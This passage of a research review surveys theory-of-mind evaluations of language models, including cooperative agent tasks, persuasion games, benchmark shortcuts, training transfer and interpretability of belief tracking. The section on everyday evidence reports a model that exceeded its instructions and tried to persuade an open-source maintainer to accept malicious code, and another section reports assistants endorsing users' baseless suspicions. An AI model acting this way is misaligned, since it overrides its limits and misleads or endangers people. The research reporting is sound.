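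A language-model agent writes the tasks, and two other models judge them, partly to make sure that the private information doesn't give away a plan. That information can include "you cannot enter the kitchen" but not "ask agent 1 to open the fridge". When the researchers relaxed this rule, the average pass rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 percent, because agents could follow instructions without reasoning about what their partners knew.

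Finally, agents attempt each task with all the secrets revealed to everyone. If they fail, the task is rejected, because the problem may lie in finding or moving objects. Without this check, 51 percent of the generated tasks were impossible for the agents even with full information.

The task writer also sees examples of earlier tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.2 had failed 80 percent of these examples for the standard split and 90 percent for the hard split. The examples are meant to make new tasks difficult for the same reasons, so that the test can remain challenging as models improve.

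One failure shows what the tasks require. Agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, in a kitchen it couldn't enter. Agent 1 knew where the frame was but not where it should go. Agent 0 spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone about the cabinet. By then, agent 1 had guessed cabinet 40 and sent agent 2 there with the frame, and the episode was nearly over. To avoid this, agent 0 only had to consider that its partners might act without a fact that it alone had.

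### Do models know more than they can use?

Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times and counted a run as successful if the objects ended up in the right state. They tested the parts of the goal about knowledge with questions at the end, such as what another agent would say about the fridge. On the hard split, none of the seven models completed a single task in all three runs, yet on average they answered 45 percent of the belief questions correctly. The researchers conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

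Those two figures measure different things, because the zero is all-runs success and the 45 percent is an average over single runs. The single-run averages for both abilities are easier to compare:

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: beliefs | Hard: acting | Hard: beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
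| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard split, the gap is still large by this measure, at about 5 percent for acting and 45 for beliefs. By all-runs success, it is 0 against about 16 percent. But on the standard split there is no gap on average, with both figures at about 19 percent, and both Gemini models acted considerably better than they reported beliefs. "Can say but not do" describes o3 fairly well and Gemini Flash badly. (Some runs for the last three models are missing and count as failures, so their scores may be too low.)

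Another odd result is that acting scores fell by almost three-quarters from standard to hard tasks, while belief scores more than doubled. If the hard tasks simply required more theory of mind, both scores should have fallen. It isn't clear why the belief questions became easier. Perhaps less happens in a failed task, so there is less to keep track of.

The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the gap. According to an appendix, they kept only tasks that a target model failed with private information and solved with full information. They didn't select tasks for wrong answers about beliefs. As with ExploreToM's search for difficult stories, selecting for one kind of failure makes the corresponding score, here the acting score, low almost by construction. Two of the seven models in the table, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, were target models. The Gemini models weren't,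 yet Gemini Pro's acting score still fell from 39.2 to 6.7 percent, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Something in the hard tasks must be difficult for models in general.

The scores of zero are based on few tasks. The reported percentages are consistent with 40 tasks per split, not the full 150. Gemini Pro's hard score, for example, corresponds to eight tasks that it solved once each in three attempts. A model that could reliably solve one hard task in 20 would still have about a 13 percent chance of solving none in a sample of 40 (0.95^40).

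Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In eight of them, an agent did something and never told the partner who needed to know. This is a lapse, but success depends only on the state of the objects, so not telling a partner can cause a failure only if the partner needed the information to act. Testing each of the seven models on the same 40 tasks with every secret revealed would separate the effect of private information from the difficulty of working in a simulated house.

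### Creating a belief by moving people around

An agent in EnactToM has to work with what its partners believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026), a model has to change what others believe without saying anything to them. The study reverses the ExploreToM task, in which a model reads a story and answers questions about it. Here the model receives a list of beliefs and has to produce a story in which the characters hold them. The model can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their properties.

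A model could give Sally her usual false belief by bringing her into the room while the marble is in the basket, sending her out, and moving the marble to the box. To make Anne wrongly think that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, the model could let both of them see it there, send Anne out, and move the marble to the box while Sally watches.

The researchers combined 24 basic goals into 120 goals of different sizes and set each in five places, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. They tested six models and 40 people. Each person did 15 tasks by dragging characters and objects around a screen, after passing two easy ones to show they could use the interface.

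GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. Its results varied more than people's did across settings that differed only in names and details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people on the false-belief tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse.

Both people and models found it harder to create false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high on false-belief tasks as on true-belief tasks. An 80 percent success rate on the true-belief tasks, for example, would correspond to about 40 percent on the false-belief ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. But the gap probably reflects the difficulty of the tasks more than honesty. A model can create a true belief just by letting someone see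 what is there, but to create a false one it also has to control what that person misses. If a model became better at planning, the gap could disappear without any change in the model's aims.

The study also included a question-and-answer version of every task. Most of the newer models did better at answering than at acting, and Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times as high when it only had to answer. But GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so not every language model is better at reporting beliefs than at acting on them.

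GPT-5's tasks were much simpler than the ones in EnactToM. GPT-5 saw everything, controlled every character and had no partners with plans of their own. The characters didn't consider why it moved them. The kind of bookkeeping program that could answer ExploreToM's questions could also solve these tasks by trying sequences of moves.

### Finding out what someone wants

Real people have beliefs and wishes that a persuader has to discover. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) makes this discovery part of its test, a game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, A, B and C, and the persuader wants the target to choose A. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five and starts out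 preferring C.

The persuader may not lie, so it can influence the target only by choosing which facts to reveal. In one game, the target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. It will switch to A if it learns that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if it also learns that B slows development and increases trust, it will choose B. In every game, the persuader can win by revealing two particular facts but loses if it reveals everything.

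The target is a program that accepts whatever it is told and chooses the option that best fits its values. It answers questions about its knowledge and values but never volunteers information, and flattery or eloquence has no effect on it. The persuader can see the target's knowledge and values on the screen in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

The 124 human participants won 29 percent of the hidden games and 22 percent of the revealed ones, a difference that was not significant. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win about 7.5 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78 percent of the revealed games. In the hidden games, its win rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's and not significantly better than the 10 percent that the researchers allowed for chance.

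The model could clearly work out which facts to reveal once it knew what the target wanted, but it had trouble finding that out. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40 percent of games, whichever condition they were in, while none of the five language models did so in more than 23 percent. Moore and colleagues think people ask because they have an implicit causal model of others. This is plausible, but people's scores were low and very uneven, with some participants never winning and others winning every time. The language models' failure to ask may also be a habit rather than a gap in understanding, since companies train chat models mainly to answer questions. Instructing the models to find out what the target knows and wants before revealing anything would help to distinguish the two, much as the reminders did in SimpleToM.

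### Persuading people without understanding them

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's later model o3. In the first experiment, the target was again the program. In the second, people played its role, with values that the researchers had assigned to them. In the third, people kept their own opinions, and the researchers measured whether these changed.

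When the target was the program, o3 again did very well if it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance if it had to ask about them. People did moderately well in both conditions. When the targets were human, o3 beat the human persuaders. Moore and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion doesn't require planning based on someone's mental states, because people also respond to rhetoric.

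Unlike the program, the human targets may also have mentioned what they cared about without being asked, which would have let o3 skip the step it did worst. The researchers report that the results depended partly on how cooperative the targets were. O3's lead was also significant only in the revealed conditions, where it had information about the target from the start. It may therefore have been good at using information about people, even though the first experiment showed that it was bad at obtaining it.

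Other studies provide strong evidence that AI can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The UK's AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies of AI influence, with more than 80,000 participants in total. In *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), its researchers write that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

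Such systems could be persuasive without understanding their listeners very well. A charity's leaflet can persuade thousands of readers without containing a model of any of them, because it only needs an argument that works on many people. A language model has read a vast number of arguments, can quickly produce relevant facts on almost any subject, and doesn't get tired or irritated. Each of these would make it more persuasive even if it sent everyone the same messages. In MindGames, none of these advantages affected the program, and o3's success in the hidden games disappeared.

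Models also don't seem especially good at predicting how much language models change people's beliefs. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured how far people's beliefs moved in 1,035 conversations with language models that gave everyday advice. Leading models then predicted the size of each change. Their predictions correlated with the real changes at only 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for 9 to 25 percent of the variation, and consistently underestimated how much people would move. Predicting belief change from a written conversation is a different task from persuading someone, so a model could be better at one than the other. Still, if models persuaded people by understanding them accurately, one would expect better predictions.

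Total persuasion scores can't show whether a model was more persuasive because it adapted its arguments to the listener, however large the sample. To test this directly, researchers could record the arguments a model gave one person and present them to another who started with the same opinion but had different reasons for it. Adapting the arguments mattered if the second person's opinion changed much less than the first's, and added nothing if it changed as much.

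### Hearing one side of a story

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel usually want to understand someone who isn't in the conversation. The assistant hears about that person only from the user, who may have missed or misread something. Nobody can look up what that person wanted, so the assistant's answer is hard to score.

Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, avoids this problem by simulating the quarrel. The researchers give one AI agent a hidden motive and have it interact with several others, one of which represents the user. This simulated user then tells the assistant under test what happened. The assistant has to infer the first agent's motive, which the researchers already know because they chose it.

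The results come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* ("Does AI understand you better as you keep talking, or just agree with you more?", 2026). The researchers tested 12 models and released more than 20,000 examples. The models were markedly less accurate when they heard the user's account than when they saw the full events. Accuracy fell further when the account was biased, which the researchers could arrange by making the simulated user more confident or more insecure. Some models endorsed and strengthened baseless suspicions. In the report's example, an assistant might encourage an employee's belief that a colleague is out to get him when the colleague is trying to help.

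Longer conversations didn't reliably fix this. The assistant could ask questions, but models tended to stay consistent with what they had already said, so an early mistake could become entrenched. Similarly, models in MindGames often didn't ask about the target when they could have.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because users sometimes leave out the detail needed to answer the question. A model's answer should therefore be compared with what a careful person could infer from the same account. According to the news report, models often needed more detail than people did to reach the right answer, which suggests that missing information isn't the only cause, but the report gives no figures for models or people. The known answer establishes only which motive the researchers gave the agent, and the agent may act on that motive in a way that no observer could recognise.

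An assistant in this position also has to infer what the user thinks and wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suggest that models side with people who ask "am I in the wrong?" partly because they underestimate how often users want information instead of reassurance. They ask the models to state their assumptions so that others can check them. If this explanation is right, some flattery is a theory of mind error about the user, and it leads to further errors about the people the user describes.

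Assistants also increasingly deal with other people directly. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that arrange meetings or buy products for a user. It scores both how much value an agent obtains for the user and how carefully it acts, so an agent can't earn full marks just because it happened to get an easy seller.

### Evidence from everyday use

Very little of this evidence comes from ordinary use. The partners in Melting Pot, Concordia, EnactToM and Google's study were software. The people in MindGames were paid participants who knew they were in an experiment. The donations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were real, but they don't measure whether the AI understood people.

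Evidence from outside experiments is mostly anecdotal. AISI reports that in the summer of 2026 a model trying to solve a security challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model was trying to change a real person's behaviour, but a single case can't show how well it understood that person. FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was generally perceptive about politics but misjudged people's aims often enough that the writer became wary of its advice on such matters. The company suggests asking the model to list everyone's aims first so that the user can correct the list. It doesn't say how often the model made this mistake or whether human forecasters made it less often.

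Better evidence would require asking both sides. Two colleagues who disagreed could each write down privately what they wanted and what they thought the other wanted. One of them could then describe the disagreement to an assistant, and researchers could compare the assistant's conclusions with what the other colleague wrote. People don't always know or admit their own motives, so the answers would be less certain than in a simulation, but the misunderstandings would be real rather than invented.

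## Training on some social tasks and testing on others

All the tests so far leave some doubt about what a model had already seen in training. Researchers can remove part of this doubt by doing some of the training themselves. They test a model on two social tasks, train it on one, and then test it again on the other. If its score on the untrained task rises, something it learned carried over. The researchers know exactly which stories they added, so they know how the untrained task differs from those stories.

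Training a model on some social tasks and testing it on others is the most direct test of generalisation, but the vast amount of text that companies had already used to train these models may include both sets of tasks. Comparing a model's scores before and after the added training controls for much of this earlier exposure. The added training could still raise a score, though, by bringing out an ability the model already had.

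This design predates today's chatbots. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), researchers trained a neural network to predict how 40 simulated agents would move, then tested it on 40 others. Objects sometimes swapped places outside an agent's field of view, so the agents could act on false beliefs.

Studies of language models use two main kinds of training, both of which change the model permanently, unlike the brief training that Saxena and colleagues reset after each question. In supervised training, the model gets questions with their right answers, and each step makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a question and a program checks the results. A common method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

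advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer gets one point, the right attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely. The program checks only the answer and its format, so a shortcut that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

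### Large gains that did not carry over

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions from Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. They trained seven versions, one for each combination of the three sets. For testing, they held back OpenToM, a set of longer stories about people who move objects, and FANToM questions that ask for a list of everyone who knows a fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models, including the untrained model, which reasoned step by step.

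| Training data | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (held out) | FANToM lists (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every version improved greatly on the kinds of questions it had practised, but none gained more than three points on either held-out set. The result for FANToM lists is especially striking because the conversations were like those in training and only the form of the question had changed. Lists are harder because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, but a model that judges each of five people in a conversation correctly 92 percent of the time should still complete about 66 percent of the lists (0.92^5).

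Sarangi and Salam also left Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions out of training. After training on the first three orders, the model scored 73 percent on first-order questions, 78 on second-order, 87 on third-order and 94 on fourth-order. The untrained model had scored lower on higher orders, which people also find harder. In another version, training on fourth-order questions alone lowered the first-order score from 66 to 35 percent. Anyone who can work out what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carl thinks Dana thinks should also be able to work out what Ann thinks. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model was exploiting patterns in Hi-ToM's templates.

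### Similar scores with and without reasoning

Three months earlier, *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had reported results that looked much more encouraging. The team trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 questions. About two-thirds were in the style of Hi-ToM, up to the third order, and the rest came from ExploreToM. One copy of each model was trained with reinforcement learning and another with supervised training on the answers alone. The training data included no fourth-order questions or ToMi stories.

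| Parameters | Fourth order: untrained | Reinforcement | Supervised | ToMi: untrained | Reinforcement | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 29.4% | 54.3% | 77.8% |
| 3 billion | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% | 47.8% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| 7 billion | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 54.7% | 74.0% | 80.9% |

Supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning in most of these tests, although it did not require the models to reason. Some of the models that were trained to reason with reinforcement learning did much less of it by the end. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88 percent shorter during reinforcement learning, while its score on Hi-ToM nearly doubled. The smallest models often repeated their answer where the reasoning should have been.

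Larger models kept reasoning, and their reasoning was useful. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 31 to 92 percent. Accuracy was still 77 percent when they removed the reasoning's final sentence, which often contained the answer.

Lu and colleagues therefore claim only that these benchmarks don't require reasoning about beliefs, not that the models can't do it. Supervised training also reduced the models' scores on a set of school maths problems almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left them unchanged. The supervised models may have learned to answer immediately, without working through the problem first.

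### Looking for tricks in the benchmarks

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut that would explain why fourth-order questions became so easy. A program can usually find the answer on Hi-ToM by checking where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room.

In one story, Jackson leaves a cellar while some corn is in a blue chest, and Charlotte then moves the corn to a green crate while Benjamin is there. Where does Jackson think Benjamin thinks the corn is? The right answer is the blue chest, and the rule gives that answer without using any information about Benjamin. It answers 95 percent of Hi-ToM's questions correctly, and 99 percent of the third- and fourth-order questions.

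To look for such rules systematically, Zhong and colleagues gave a language model a sample of a benchmark's questions and answers and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They turned each suggestion into a short program and ran it on other questions. They flagged the benchmark if a program beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points.

They also tested whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, gave away the right answer. For this they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another:

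I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) log [p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y))]

Here Z is the feature and Y is whether the option is correct. The result is zero if Z gives no information about Y. The researchers rescaled it so that 1 would mean Z predicts Y perfectly, averaged it over several features, and flagged any benchmark that scored 0.15 or more.

The researchers checked eight benchmarks and set aside four: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ToMi and ExploreToM. On some two-option FANToM questions, one option says that the text "does not provide" the information, and the other is always right. On ExploreToM, two rules together score 87 percent. One rule answers questions about a room with the only room in the story or the one it emphasises most. The other answers questions about a container with the last container mentioned.

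Some of the rules found in the audit aren't shortcuts in the usual sense. The two main rules for ToMi are to name the last container if the question asks where something "really" is, and the first if it asks where it was "at the beginning". Those are control questions, and the rules are the correct way to answer them. Having many easy questions makes ToMi poor training material, but it doesn't show that its belief questions can be answered with a shortcut. The Hi-ToM rule is a much more serious problem because it works on belief questions.

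### Opposite results from ExploreToM stories

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM and tested it on Hi-ToM. Its ExploreToM score rose from 62 percent to about 95, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 44 percent to about 35, whichever training method they used. Sarangi and Salam had found a similar fall. A model that has learned to name the last container would often be wrong on Hi-ToM, where people tend to leave before the object's final move.

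ExploreToM, which generates stories with a program that tracks every character's beliefs, had found the opposite in 2024. Supervised training on these stories raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 30 to 59 percent on Hi-ToM, from 68 to 95 percent on ToMi, and from 75 to 81 percent on BigToM. On OpenToM, where accuracy was measured differently on a scale from 0 to 1, the model improved from 0.39 to 0.46. Only FANToM showed no benefit, with scores close to zero before and after training. The researchers suspected that this was because FANToM's conversations can be more than three times as long as the longest training stories.

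The amount and mix of training data may explain the conflicting results on Hi-ToM. The ExploreToM team used 79,700 questions, almost 90 times as many as Sarangi and Salam took from the same source. The team included both bare events and prose, and balanced the number of questions across story types. In a separate experiment, the team varied the share of training stories that required theory of mind and found that a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. The same generator can therefore produce training data that teaches belief tracking or data that mostly rewards naming the last container.

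### Training on the remaining benchmarks

Zhong and colleagues ran their main experiments on the four benchmarks that passed the audit. OpenToM and the conversation benchmark ToMATO use only text, while MMToM and MuMA-ToM combine text with video. On the text benchmarks, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did better than supervised training in every transfer test.

| Training | Test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement |
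|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, first order | OpenToM, second order | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| ToMATO, first order | ToMATO, second order | 62.2% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| OpenToM, households | Hospital | 45.3% | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| OpenToM, households | Museum | 47.0% | 76.0% | 88.7% |
| OpenToM, households | Airport or plane | 46.7% | 76.7% | 88.3% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

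The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 89.1 percent on household stories and lost less than two points in each new setting, while the supervised model lost six to eight. But GPT-5 had rewritten the stories so that their logic stayed the same, so this tests only how the models handle new content.

Small changes that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", lowered the reinforcement-trained model's score on OpenToM from 89 to 81 percent and the supervised model's from 83 to 66. These changes resemble Ullman's, and the lower scores suggest that both models still relied to some extent on the usual pattern.

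The step from first to second order is more impressive. A model that practised both orders scored 87.7 percent on OpenToM's second-order questions, and practising only the first order produced about two-thirds of that model's improvement. The missing third suggests that the model that practised only the first order had not learned a fully general way to nest one belief inside another. It got only 59 percent right when the question asked for an object's exact location.

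Transfer to other benchmarks was much weaker, with a gain of only 2.9 points on ToMATO. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is hard to interpret because Zhong and colleagues had found two simple rules that score 87 percent on that benchmark, and a model could improve just by following those rules more often. Sarangi and Salam's best result on OpenToM was a gain of 2.6 points, which they counted as a failure to generalise. The two studies' clearest results on transfer between benchmarks are therefore nearly the same, even though their conclusions are opposite.

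### A network that had read nothing else

One way to control for pretraining is to train a model from scratch. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) did this with a language model of about 370 million parameters, using only Sally-Anne scenes. In each scene, four to six characters entered a room, moved an object among three or four containers, and left. The model's vocabulary for characters and things was limited to 12 names, ten containers and four objects. Its training data contained more than a million first-order questions, but none about what one person thinks another thinks.

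The network learned to answer first-order questions almost perfectly. With three containers, it then got 56 to 79 percent of second-order questions right, depending on how complicated the scenes were, and 46 to 69 percent of third-order questions. Random guessing would score 33 percent. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can progress to higher-order questions spontaneously, without other skills, much as they believe young children do.

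But guessing is too weak a comparison. Suppose the question is where Ann thinks Bob thinks the ball is. Under the researchers' rules, the answer is Bob's belief if Ann was in the room when he left, and Ann's own belief if she wasn't. The simplest scenes have four characters, who form 12 ordered pairs such as Ann and Bob, and the first person saw the second leave in only four of these. A network that ignored Bob and always gave Ann's belief would be right for the other eight pairs, and by coincidence for about a third of the four:

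8/12 + (4/12 × 1/3) ≈ 78%

The network scored 79 percent on these scenes. On the most complicated ones, with six characters, it scored 56 percent, while ignoring Bob would score about 80. The network evidently didn't ignore Bob every time, but it could have got these scores without combining the two people's perspectives. Networks with about a billion parameters scored above 80 percent, which is still close to what ignoring Bob would achieve. A better test would use only questions whose right answer differs from Ann's belief, Bob's belief and the object's real location, or would at least score separately the cases in which Ann saw Bob leave and her belief differed from his.

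### Model size and training method

Size can't explain why Sarangi and Salam were pessimistic and Zhong and colleagues optimistic, because both teams used 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Size does matter among very small models. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short "if–then" rule before each answer. On OpenToM's yes-or-no questions, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters scored about 54 percent, little better than guessing, while one with 3 billion scored 90 percent. None of these studies trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the leading models of 2026.

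The dispute over training methods may come from differences in the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes a model. Lu and colleagues, who favoured supervised training, gave it a learning rate 20 times as high as the one they used for reinforcement learning. Zhong and colleagues, who favoured reinforcement learning, gave it a rate 20 times as high as the one they used for supervised training. A higher rate isn't always better, and the best rate depends on the method, but in both studies the method with the higher rate did better. When Oh and colleagues used the same rate for both, reinforcement learning with free reasoning averaged 67.0 percent and supervised training on answers averaged 66.7 percent.

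Writing rules raised the average to 74.2 percent. However, the rule-writing models had first practised the format in supervised training, and without this practice they beat free reasoning by less than one point instead of about seven. The rules could also be nonsense. When asked where Noah would look for a sweater, the smallest model wrote, "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket," and then correctly answered that he would look in the bucket. Oh and colleagues tested the models only on new questions from the four benchmarks used in training, so their results don't show whether any of the improvement carries over to other benchmarks.

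### How different the held-out tasks are

The shortcut explanation fits much of the evidence. Sarangi and Salam trained on three of the four benchmarks that Zhong and colleagues later set aside, and the Hi-ToM rule would produce their strangest result, the ease of fourth-order questions. But shortcuts don't explain why a model trained on cleaner stories gained so little on ToMATO.

The similarity between training and test tasks explains more. Hi-ToM is a successor to ToMi, and in both, people enter rooms, move things and leave, so the models needed little adjustment to make the large gains on ToMi that Lu and colleagues found. They also needed little adjustment for hospital stories that had the same logic as household stories. Gains were small or absent when the new benchmark had different kinds of narrative and question, and even on FANToM when the conversations were familiar but the form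 of question was new.

This pattern is surprising if the benchmarks are as alike underneath as Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, argue. They had GPT-4o translate stories into seven basic actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. An ordinary program then worked out where everything was and what each character had seen or heard, and GPT-4o answered from that record. Its score rose from 61 to 88 percent on MMToM and from 42 to 89 percent on MuMA-ToM, close to human performance. Both benchmarks had passed the shortcut audit, so a benchmark can be free of simple tricks and still depend mostly on bookkeeping. (The record does some of the work that many people would count as theory of mind, since it includes what each character has seen and heard.)

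Sarangi and Salam's model nearly doubled its score on Hi-ToM but gained less than one point on OpenToM, where people also move objects in front of some characters and out of sight of others. If one method of bookkeeping can serve so many benchmarks, a model that had learned it from Hi-ToM should have improved on OpenToM too. The model had probably learned which answers Hi-ToM's templates tend to have, rather than the bookkeeping that would produce them.

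## What happens inside a model when it tracks a belief

Sarangi and Salam had to use the pattern of their model's scores to infer what it had learned. With an open model, researchers can also examine the computation itself. Two computations that give the same answers on familiar stories may give different answers on new ones. If we knew which one a model used, we could predict some of its mistakes without writing a test for each.

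### Reading a belief and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each word, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Components called attention heads carry information forward from earlier words.

One way to study a model's activations is to record them for many stories and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them alone whether a character's belief is true or false. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe could perfectly distinguish the believed colour from the real one using the activations at the colour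 words. But the part of those activations that controlled the model's answer worked in much the same way for both.

The other way is to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Researchers can copy in activations from another story (patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). This needs careful controls because a random push can also change an answer. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a steering direction calculated by simple averaging changed the answer 48 percent of the time, while random directions of the same size changed it 16 to 58 percent of the time.

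*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an early study by Zhu and colleagues in 2024 that used both probing and steering on two models with about 7 billion parameters. Steering along the directions the probes had found changed the models' scores, even on tasks the probes had not been trained for. But the models' representation of a character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes in wording, while their representation of the facts was fairly stable.

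### Detecting that a belief is out of date

In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues published a more detailed account. They worked mainly with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of the tests on Google's Gemma-2-27B. They patched each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads separately, using pairs of stories that differed in a controlled way.

In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Elm Avenue. In a matching story, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches the owner move it to Elm Avenue, so she will again look on Elm Avenue. The researchers copied a head's output from the first story into the second. If the head carried the answer, the model's answer should stay the same. If it carried the information that Alice's belief was outdated, the model should shift towards Juniper Lane,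 where the truck started in the second story. Juniper Lane is the wrong answer in both stories, so copying the first story's answer couldn't cause this shift.

The heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. A second set of story pairs changed the answer but kept the state of Alice's belief the same. These pairs identified a largely different group of heads, mostly in layers 36 to 46, that retrieve the answer. When both the belief state and the answer changed, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the result for each head with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the individual sets. The sum predicted the results equally well in Gemma.

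Sahin and colleagues then looked for the same heads in two tasks that don't involve beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the picture shows it. In the other, the model reads a few lines of Python code and has to say what list `b` contains after list `a` changes. If the code created `b` with `b = a.copy()`, `b` stays as it was. If it used `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

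The pattern of effects across heads was similar in all three tasks. The correlation was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.87 between beliefs and code.

To test whether the tasks shared a signal as well as a location, the researchers steered 22 of the heads with the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date cases. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. On belief questions, the signal from belief stories shifted the model's preference towards the other answer by 20.9 logits, the signal from photographs by 23.2, and the signal from code by 15.6. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own signal.

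| Questions about | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The photograph signal's success on belief questions is striking because the researchers estimated the belief signal from the same prompts they tested it on, which should have given the belief signal an advantage. But the other rows show that the signals are not interchangeable. The belief and photograph stories also use the same three plots, so strong transfer between them is less surprising than transfer to or from code.

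The model could have used word order as a shortcut, since the out-of-date location always came first in the stories. The code task let the researchers vary position separately. Similarities between the heads' outputs correlated much more strongly with whether the code used a copy or a shared list (0.85) than with any measure of position (0.21 at most).

Shifting the model's attention doesn't always change its answer. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model just before the retrieval heads. Removing the "false belief" signal made those heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one, as predicted. But accuracy on false-belief questions fell only from 96.9 to 94.2 percent, about the same as after a random push, so other parts of the model must also contribute to its answers about false beliefs. Adding the signal to true-belief questions had a larger effect,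 lowering accuracy from 92.9 to 64.4 percent, compared with 85.8 percent after a random push.

### Do other studies find the same thing?

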